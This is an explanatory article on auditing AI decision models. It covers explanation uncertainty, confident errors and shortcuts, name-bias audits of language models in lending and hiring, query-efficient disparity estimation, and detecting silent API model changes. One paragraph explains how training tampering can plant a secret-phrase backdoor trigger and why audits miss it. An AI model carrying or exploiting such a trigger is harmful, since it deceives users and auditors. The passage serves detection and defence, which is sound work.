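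The last step uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown value from known values at similar inputs. Here it predicts a patient's explanation from other patients' explanations, and GPEC outputs the uncertainty of that prediction. The uncertainty is high where the boundary winds, because few patients there count as similar. If the explanation method itself gives variable results, GPEC adds that uncertainty too.

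In a test with an artificial boundary that oscillated faster towards the centre, GPEC's uncertainty was highest there. Hill and colleagues also trained models with penalties that made them simpler. As the penalty increased, the average uncertainty fell from 2.67 to 0.25 on a set of German credit records and from 0.38 to 0.06 on pictures of clothing, but it hardly changed on CIFAR-10. These tests show that GPEC follows the shape of the boundary, which it does almost by definition. A more informative test would check whether neighbouring inputs receive more contradictory explanations where GPEC's uncertainty is high.

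This problem arises only when the boundary is complicated. The bank's linear model avoids it because its gradient is the same everywhere, but Paiton and colleagues found strongly curved boundaries in image networks, and Zhao and colleagues found ragged ones in language models that learned from examples in a prompt. Smoothing the boundary would make explanations more consistent, but the auditor would then be explaining a different model.

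Two conflicting explanations can both be correct. Changing cholesterol slightly may be the quickest way to change one patient's diagnosis, while changing sodium is quickest for the other. But neither explanation shows that the model generally relies on that feature. An auditor can explain several neighbouring inputs, note which features recur, and then change those features to see whether the diagnosis changes.

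The auditor should also run the explanation more than once on the same input, because otherwise they could mistake noise in the method for a difference between two patients. LIME and a related method, KernelSHAP, make random changes to an input to see how the model responds, so their results can vary for the same input. Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, repeated such explanations for 1,000 inputs from each of two datasets. LIME's ranking of features hardly varied for 69% of the inputs in a diabetes dataset, but for only just over a quarter of those in a larger artificial one. More complex models also had less stable explanations.

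### What low confidence doesn't find

An auditor who examines only the inputs a model is least confident about will miss its confident errors. This can happen even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose such a model gives 9,000 images a confidence of 98% and another 1,000 a confidence of 70%. It will misclassify about 180 images in the first group and 300 in the second. An auditor who checks only the second group will find most of the errors but miss 38% of them.

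The ranking is worse if the model is overconfident. Booth and colleagues note that such a model may give few or no ambiguous examples and many confident errors. They searched for these errors directly with a generator that left out one class. If the generator never produces bags, any picture that the classifier confidently labels "bag" is a mistake. Confidence averaged 97% on the pictures they found this way and 98% in a similar search for false 8s. Ordinary test images would have worked poorly for this search because they contained few confident errors, and most of those were images that people had mislabeled.

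A shortcut that holds throughout the training data can be just as hard to find. Suppose every X-ray of a sick patient carries a hospital's marker and no healthy one does. A classifier starts at a logit of −3, adds 6 for the marker and 1 for visible signs of disease. Sick patients get a logit of 4 and a 98% probability of disease, while healthy ones get −3 and 5%. No ordinary X-ray is near the boundary. If other details vary enough to bring a few images close to it, people studying those images will notice these details instead of the marker, because the marker still matches the diagnosis in every image.

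Editing a clear case reveals this shortcut. Removing the marker from a sick patient's X-ray lowers the logit to −2 and changes the diagnosis. Removing the signs of disease instead lowers the logit only to 3, so the diagnosis stays the same. A counterfactual search that starts from the same X-ray could also find the marker, so the shortcut is missed when inputs are selected by uncertainty, but not by every method that uses the boundary. However, a generator trained on the same data may be unable to produce images of disease without the marker, much as the face generator had difficulty producing images of women with beards.

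Hidden triggers are even harder to find. Someone who can tamper with a model's training may teach it to give a chosen answer whenever a prompt contains a secret phrase. Without the phrase, the model can behave normally and have an ordinary boundary, so its borderline inputs don't reveal the trigger. If the trigger is a particular sequence of four tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences to try. A search that follows small changes in the logits won't help if an incomplete phrase doesn't affect them. Clear cases also miss the trigger unless one happens to contain the phrase. An auditor who suspects a trigger would have to look for it in the training data or in the model's internal activity.

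To find more ordinary errors and shortcuts, an auditor can also check the model's answers on a random sample of confident inputs. If the model makes no errors on 300 such inputs, its error rate among confident answers is probably below 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce at least one error in 95% of samples that size. Checking answers won't reveal a shortcut that always gives the right answer, so the auditor has to edit some of these inputs as well.

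### Which claims need clear cases too?

Borderline inputs alone can show that a concept can change a model's decision. If adding a steady job gets several borderline applicants approved, and irrelevant edits of similar size don't, then a steady job affects the decision for applicants like them. Two versions of one applicant, on either side of the boundary, can also locate that applicant's threshold along one direction, such as income. If the bank claims that citizenship never affects its decisions, a single well-controlled pair that differs only in citizenship and gets different decisions is enough to refute the claim.

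An auditor who sees only decisions also needs applicants further from the boundary to claim that a steady job matters more than savings, because either a job or savings can change a borderline decision. Clear cases matter even more for the claim that a concept has no effect, because borderline pairs can miss a condition such as the citizenship requirement. The claim that a classifier detects disease and not a hospital marker also needs edited clear cases, because the disease and the marker may always appear together in ordinary X-rays.

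## How can auditors use borderline inputs?

Borderline inputs can help an auditor of a loan model find factors that nobody suspected, and they are very good for detecting that the lender has quietly replaced the model since the last audit. An auditor can measure a known disparity more efficiently by choosing the inputs whose results they are least able to predict, whether or not the model is sure about them.

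### Finding factors the model doesn't mention

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for factors that change a language model's decisions but don't appear in its stated reasons. Their program sorts the applications into ten groups of similar texts and shows three from each group to a language model, which proposes concepts that might affect the decision, such as the applicant's religion or how formally the application is written. The program doesn't give this model the audited model's answers. For each concept, the program writes two versions of an application, one with the concept added or strengthened and one with it removed. Another model discards concepts whose edits also change something else, which removed 42% of the candidates.

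The audited model then decides on both versions. Pairs in which it approves both or rejects both provide no evidence that the concept matters, so only pairs with opposite decisions count. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, compares how many of these pairs favour each version. If the concept has no effect, random variation in the model's answers should favour each version about equally often. For a single concept, a split of 60 to 40 would just be significant at the 5% level. The program tests many concepts, so it divides the 5% by their number. With 50 concepts, the split would have to be about 67 to 33. The program also drops a concept if the model cites it as a reason in more than 30% of the pairs with opposite decisions.

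In one case, adding a sentence about belonging to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's loan approvals by 3.7 percentage points across 2,500 applications. Religion was among the stated reasons in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. The reported significance level implies the decisions differed in roughly 350 of the 2,500 pairs. In about 220 of these, the model approved only the minority-religion version, and in about 130 it approved only the other version. The remaining 2,150 or so pairs took as much compute to run but did not affect the test.

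Arcuschin and colleagues applied the program to 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. They tested seven models: two sizes of Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. Most effects in hiring were 3 to 5 percentage points, and effects across all tasks ranged from 1.5 to 6. Every gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. The program also found factors that earlier audits had not tested for. For example, signs of good English raised loan approvals by up to 4.8 points in the Gemma models, and a formal tone raised them by up to 4.4.

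The program fairly reliably finds strong effects among the concepts it tests. When Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour or disfavour a concept, the program detected 34 of 40 such biases and always got the direction right. They describe their effect sizes as lower bounds because the strict tests miss weak effects. But strict tests also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. A concept with a true effect of 2 points is most likely to pass when chance raises the estimate to 3 or 4, so an auditor should measure each discovered effect again on new applications.

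The program doesn't select applications for being borderline. Doing so could reduce the number an auditor needs. Suppose a concept flips the decision for 2% of applicants, always in the same direction, and all of them are among the 10% closest to the decision boundary. An auditor who wants 100 flipped pairs then needs about 5,000 random applications but only about 500 borderline ones.

The gain is smaller if the model's answers vary from run to run, because random flips are also most common near the boundary. For a concept with a small effect, one pair from an applicant whom the model approves half the time provides about as much evidence as 2.4 pairs from applicants it approves 88% of the time, or 13 pairs from those it approves 98% of the time. The auditor also has to run each application several times to find the borderline ones, which is more worthwhile if they then use the same applications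 to test many concepts.

But borderline applicants aren't representative. In the example, the concept changes the decision for 20% of them, ten times the rate among all applicants. The auditor can correct for this by weighting the results, but weighting won't reveal a condition that all the borderline applicants happen to meet, such as the citizenship requirement.

### Does bias concentrate in borderline cases?

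People's bias in hiring seems to depend on how clear the case is. In an experiment from 1988–1989, white participants evaluated Black and white candidates for a job. They didn't discriminate when a candidate's qualifications were clearly strong or clearly weak, but they did when the right decision was less obvious. Ten years later, participants reported less prejudice, but their decisions followed the same pattern.

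If a model accepts applicants whose scores exceed a threshold, and a certain name lowers every applicant's score by the same small amount, the name will change decisions only for applicants just above the threshold. A concentration of flipped decisions near the boundary therefore doesn't show that the name lowers scores more for borderline applicants than for others.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) measured how well closeness to the threshold predicts which decisions depend on protected attributes. Barach trained a simple model on US census records to predict high incomes, as a stand-in for a hiring system. He then reset each person's sex, race and age group to a common baseline and recalculated the score. This changed 8.0% of the decisions. Closeness to the threshold predicted which ones changed with an AUC of 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing.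 Membership of a disadvantaged group had an AUC of 0.672. The share of a score's explanation that came from protected attributes, a measure that ignores the threshold, had an AUC of 0.265, worse than guessing.

The size of the score change did better than closeness, with an AUC of 0.963. Barach points out that closeness doesn't show why an applicant is close, since many have middling qualifications and would get the same decision whatever their sex or race. But his comparison makes the score change look more useful than it is. Anyone who has calculated both scores can find every changed decision by checking whether the scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Barach also reports that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest score changes finds 55% of the people the model rejected because of protected attributes. All such people together account for only 0.9% of decisions, and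 the same check would find every one of them.

For language models, the closest evidence comes from *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024), which tested models on real mortgage applications with the applicant's stated race and credit score varied. GPT-4 Turbo approved Black applicants less often than otherwise identical white applicants, by 8.5 percentage points when credit scores were average and 13.3 points when they were low. The gap could be larger for low scores simply because those applicants are closer to the approval threshold. But the gap in recommended interest rates, which have no threshold, also grew, from 0.35 to 0.47 percentage points. This suggests that race itself had more influence on the riskier loans.

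But riskier applicants aren't necessarily borderline. If the bias were strongest at the boundary, the gap in interest rates should shrink again for applicants so weak that the model rejects nearly all of them. Bowen and colleagues report only that disparities exist at every level of credit quality and are larger for riskier loans. Some evidence also suggests that bias isn't concentrated at the boundary. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes JobFair, an earlier test of ten models on real résumés. Bias against men stayed much the same when the researchers changed the résumés' contents.

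Newer models often show little name bias, so there may be less bias to concentrate in borderline cases. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, also found little or no name bias in four models that screened résumés.

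Vohra and Ravikiran's null result may come partly from their choice of inputs. They used only 12 profiles in each domain. In hiring, the difference in shortlisting between Black and white names was −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to +0.2. If the 1,200 decisions in this comparison had been independent, the interval would have been more than ten times as wide. The models must have given nearly the same answer to a profile whatever name it carried, which suggests that few of the 12 profiles were borderline. A small bias could hardly have changed any of these yes-or-no decisions. The models' ratings from 1 to 5 are better evidence, because a rating can change without crossing a threshold. The ratings favoured Black names by 0.047 points.

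None of these studies sorted applications by how often the model approves them and then compared the effect of a name in each group. So we don't know whether language models are more biased in borderline cases, as people seem to be, or whether borderline decisions are just easier to flip.

### Measuring a known disparity with few queries

*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents BAFA, a method for auditors who already know which disparity to measure and have to pay for every query. In one test, the audited model scores online comments for toxicity. The auditor has about 50,000 comments, labelled by whether each is toxic and which group it concerns. The disparity is the difference between two groups in the model's AUC, which here measures how well the model ranks toxic comments above harmless ones.

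BAFA first has the audited model score a small sample balanced across groups and labels. It then trains two smaller language models, called surrogates, to imitate the audited model by reproducing those scores to within a set tolerance. Within that limit, it trains one surrogate to make the disparity as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible. If their disparities are 0.20 and 0.04, for example, the range of disparities consistent with the scores collected so far is at least 0.16 wide.

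BAFA next selects the comments on which the two surrogates' scores differ most, gets the audited model's scores for them, and retrains both surrogates. The range tends to narrow with each round. Comments chosen this way aren't typical, so BAFA also corrects for how their mix of groups and labels differs from that of the whole collection. It stops when half the width of the range is below the error the auditor will accept, and reports the midpoint.

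BAFA needed 144 queries to bring the average error below 0.02. Stratified sampling, which picks comments at random within each group and label, needed 5,956. Adding surrogates to stratified sampling cut this to 457, so most of the reduction came from the surrogates. Choosing comments by disagreement reduced the number by a further factor of about three. Hartmann and colleagues had reversed some of this model's training labels to give it an unusually large disparity, about 0.14.

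The savings were smaller in an audit of GPT-4.1-mini, which guessed people's professions from biographies. BAFA needed 340 queries to estimate the disparity to within 0.02, and stratified sampling needed 1,748. To get within 0.05, they needed 148 and 212, but that comparison means little because the true disparity was at most about 0.045. An auditor who reported zero without making any queries would also have been within 0.05.

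An auditor may also need more queries than these figures suggest. Hartmann and colleagues counted queries until the average error fell below the target, which they could do because they knew the true disparity. A real auditor has to rely on the width of BAFA's range. That range can miss the true disparity if the surrogates are too simple to imitate the audited model. In these tests, the surrogates didn't imitate it reliably until after about 500 to 750 queries.

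BAFA chooses inputs on which its surrogates disagree, and these need not be borderline for the audited model. The surrogates might score a comment 0.3 and 0.9, while the audited model confidently scores it 0.97. The query is still useful because the auditor couldn't have predicted the answer, just as the first question in a bisection is useful even if the bank's answer is clear. If both surrogates already predict a score of 0.5, querying the audited model adds little, even though the comment may be exactly borderline for that model. The disparity also depends only on how the model ranks comments, so there is no threshold for a comment to be close to.

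### Detecting a silent change

An audit applies only to the model that the auditor tested. Many companies use language models through an API, a service that receives prompts and returns answers. The provider can change the model without notice, either by mistake or to make it safer or cheaper to run. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) use borderline inputs to detect such changes from the model's answers alone.

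At a temperature of 0, a language model always picks the token with the highest logit. If the top token leads by 2 and an update changes the logits by 0.01, the model still picks that token. But if two tokens are tied for the highest logit, the same update can make the model pick one of them every time.

Low temperatures above 0 have a similar effect, because the model divides its logits by the temperature before it turns them into probabilities. If two tokens are tied at 50% each and an update puts one token's logit ahead by 0.02, that token's probability rises to 88% at a temperature of 0.01, but only to 50.5% at a temperature of 1.

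Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. As the temperature approaches 0, the information each answer gives about almost any small change in the weights grows without limit if the top tokens tie, but shrinks to zero if one token leads. With two tokens, the information is proportional to p(1 − p)/T², where p is the probability of one token and T is the temperature. Lowering T from 1 to 0.1 makes an answer 100 times as informative if the tokens tie, but only about 1/43 as informative if one token's logit is higher by 1.

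Exact ties should almost never occur, since logits can take so many values. But computers round the logits, and the same prompt can produce slightly different logits depending on which other requests the computer is processing. When two tokens are almost tied, the model can therefore choose different ones on different runs, even at a temperature of 0.

The method, called B3IT, sends very short random prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one first token. It then runs each of these prompts 50 times to record how often each token appears. To check for a change later, it runs five of the prompts three more times each. One prompt isn't enough, because a prompt with two equally likely tokens will give the same token all three times in a quarter of checks. All five would do this by chance about once in 1,000 checks.

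Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on nine small models that they had altered by further training, deleting weights or adding noise to the weights. Its AUC for telling altered models from unaltered ones was 0.90, and hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The next best method that uses only the model's answers had an AUC of 0.61 at that cost, and reached 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT still had an AUC of 0.87 when the alteration was a single training step on one example.

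Chauvin and colleagues searched for suitable prompts on 131 commercial endpoints, each of which is one provider's version of one model. With 1,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one for 73% of the endpoints. Doubling the number of prompts raised this only to 76%. The method can't work if the provider hides the first tokens the model writes, as happened with two models that reason before they answer.

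They also monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. Together AI's public records directly confirmed that it had replaced a Mistral model at one of these with a different one twice its size. Most of the other changes have no such confirmation, so the rate of false alarms in real use is uncertain.

If the API returns log-probabilities, the auditor doesn't need tied prompts. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" several times and average the log-probability of each possible next token. They repeat this later and test whether the averages have changed by more than chance would explain. On a similar set of altered models, the method had an AUC of 0.915 and cost $0.14 a year. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned log-probabilities. As with the loan model, borderline inputs are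 most useful to an auditor who sees only decisions.

Both methods show that something has changed, but not what. The cause could be new weights, new instructions or just different hardware, and the model's loan decisions may be unaffected. Tied prompts also reveal nothing about the model's concepts, since a tie between two tokens after a random letter has no connection with loans. After an alarm, the auditor has to repeat at least part of the audit.

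### An audit plan for a loan model

Suppose a lender uses a language model to approve or reject loan applications, and an auditor wants to know whether names common among Black Americans change the model's decisions. The auditor needs to submit edited applications to the same system the lender uses, with the same instructions and settings. Vohra and Ravikiran stress that an audit covers only the question format and wording it tests. The auditor also needs a random sample of past applications. If the system can return scores or log-probabilities, the auditor should collect them along with the decisions. Roy and colleagues found that numerical scores generally distinguished better from worse qualifications more reliably than pass-or-fail judgments did.

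Before starting, the auditor should write down which comparisons to make and how large an effect would matter. Checking a few tied prompts every day will also help the auditor notice if the lender or its provider replaces the model during the audit.

The auditor then runs 2,000 randomly chosen applications ten times each. Suppose the model approves 200 of them between two and eight times. These are the borderline applications, and the other 1,800 are clear cases. The auditor tests all 200 borderline applications and a random 300 of the clear ones. The auditor needs the clear cases to estimate the effect on all applicants, and they may also reveal conditions that every borderline applicant meets. The auditor should run the original applications again for the test, because some will have looked borderline in the first ten runs only by chance.

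For each application, the auditor makes two versions that differ only in the name and runs each version ten times, for a total of 10,000 queries. The names should vary, because a single name can also suggest a person's age, social class or country of birth. Vohra and Ravikiran used five names for each combination of race and gender. The auditor can also look for unsuspected factors by having a language model propose concepts, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, and having a person check the edits.

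Some pairs will get different decisions for reasons unrelated to race, so the auditor needs a baseline for how often this happens. One option is to replace each name with another from the same group. The auditor should do this on the same applications, because the number of random flips depends on how close the applications are to the boundary. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) found in *When Names Change Verdicts* that trivial edits, such as changes in punctuation, flipped about 5% of decisions, while changes of name or other demographic details flipped only 2.2%. Names are unlikely to matter less than punctuation, so the trivial edits may have been made to cases closer to the boundary. If so, 5% is too high a baseline for the demographic changes.

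Auditors also have reason to vary more than names. Basu and Chakraborty found that changing a source's prestige, for instance from a top bank's analyst to an amateur's blog, flipped 22.6% of investment recommendations.

The auditor should also check that the audit can detect a bias of the size that matters. To do this, the auditor can instruct a copy of the system to slightly favour one group, then run the same test. The planted bias should be about as small as the bias the auditor wants to rule out. Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities in rankings and reliably recovered those of 0.25 positions or more, but they wanted to rule out a disparity of 0.067 positions. An auditor who can train models can also add the matched and shuffled-label controls from the melanoma audit.

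Next, the auditor weights the results by how common each kind of application is. Suppose approvals were higher with a white-sounding name by the following amounts:

| Applications | Share of all applications | Number tested | Difference in approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 10% | 200 | 8 points |
| Clear | 90% | 300 | 0.5 points |

A simple average over the 500 tested applications gives a difference of 3.5 points. This is far too high, because 40% of the tested applications were borderline, compared with 10% of all applications. Weighting each group by its share of all applications gives 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.25 points.

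Suppose the standard errors are 2 points for the borderline applications and 0.4 for the clear ones. The weighted estimate then has a standard error of about 0.41, which gives a 95% interval from 0.4 to 2.1 points. Most of this uncertainty comes from the clear cases because they make up 90% of all applications, even though the model's answers to them vary much less. The auditor should therefore test more clear cases to make the estimate more precise, but more borderline cases to find out whether names matter at all.

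With these results, the auditor can report that names affect this system's decisions, by about 8 points among borderline applicants and 1.25 points overall. The report should give the intervals, the model version, the dates and the prompt wording. The auditor can also list the rejected applicants whom the model would usually have approved under a different name, so the lender can review those decisions.

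An auditor who finds no effect should report the largest effect the data can't rule out, not that the model is unbiased. Vohra and Ravikiran did this for hiring and ruled out a ranking penalty larger than 0.052 positions. In lending and triage, their data weren't precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as an earlier study had reported.

Auditors still have to judge whether an effect is unlawful or unfair. Arcuschin and colleagues describe what their program finds as candidates for further audit, not as findings of discrimination. A lender may have a legitimate reason to consider an applicant's income, but is unlikely to have one for considering the applicant's name.

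Finding no name effect also doesn't show that the lender approves the groups at equal rates. In Barach's census data, women's rate of favourable decisions was 8% of men's. Reversing every decision that depended on sex, race or age group raised this ratio to 45%, still well below the 80% that US regulators use as a rule of thumb. Most of the remaining gap came from features such as education and working hours, which differ between the groups. An auditor who only edits names would miss this gap, so the audit report should also give each group's approval rate.
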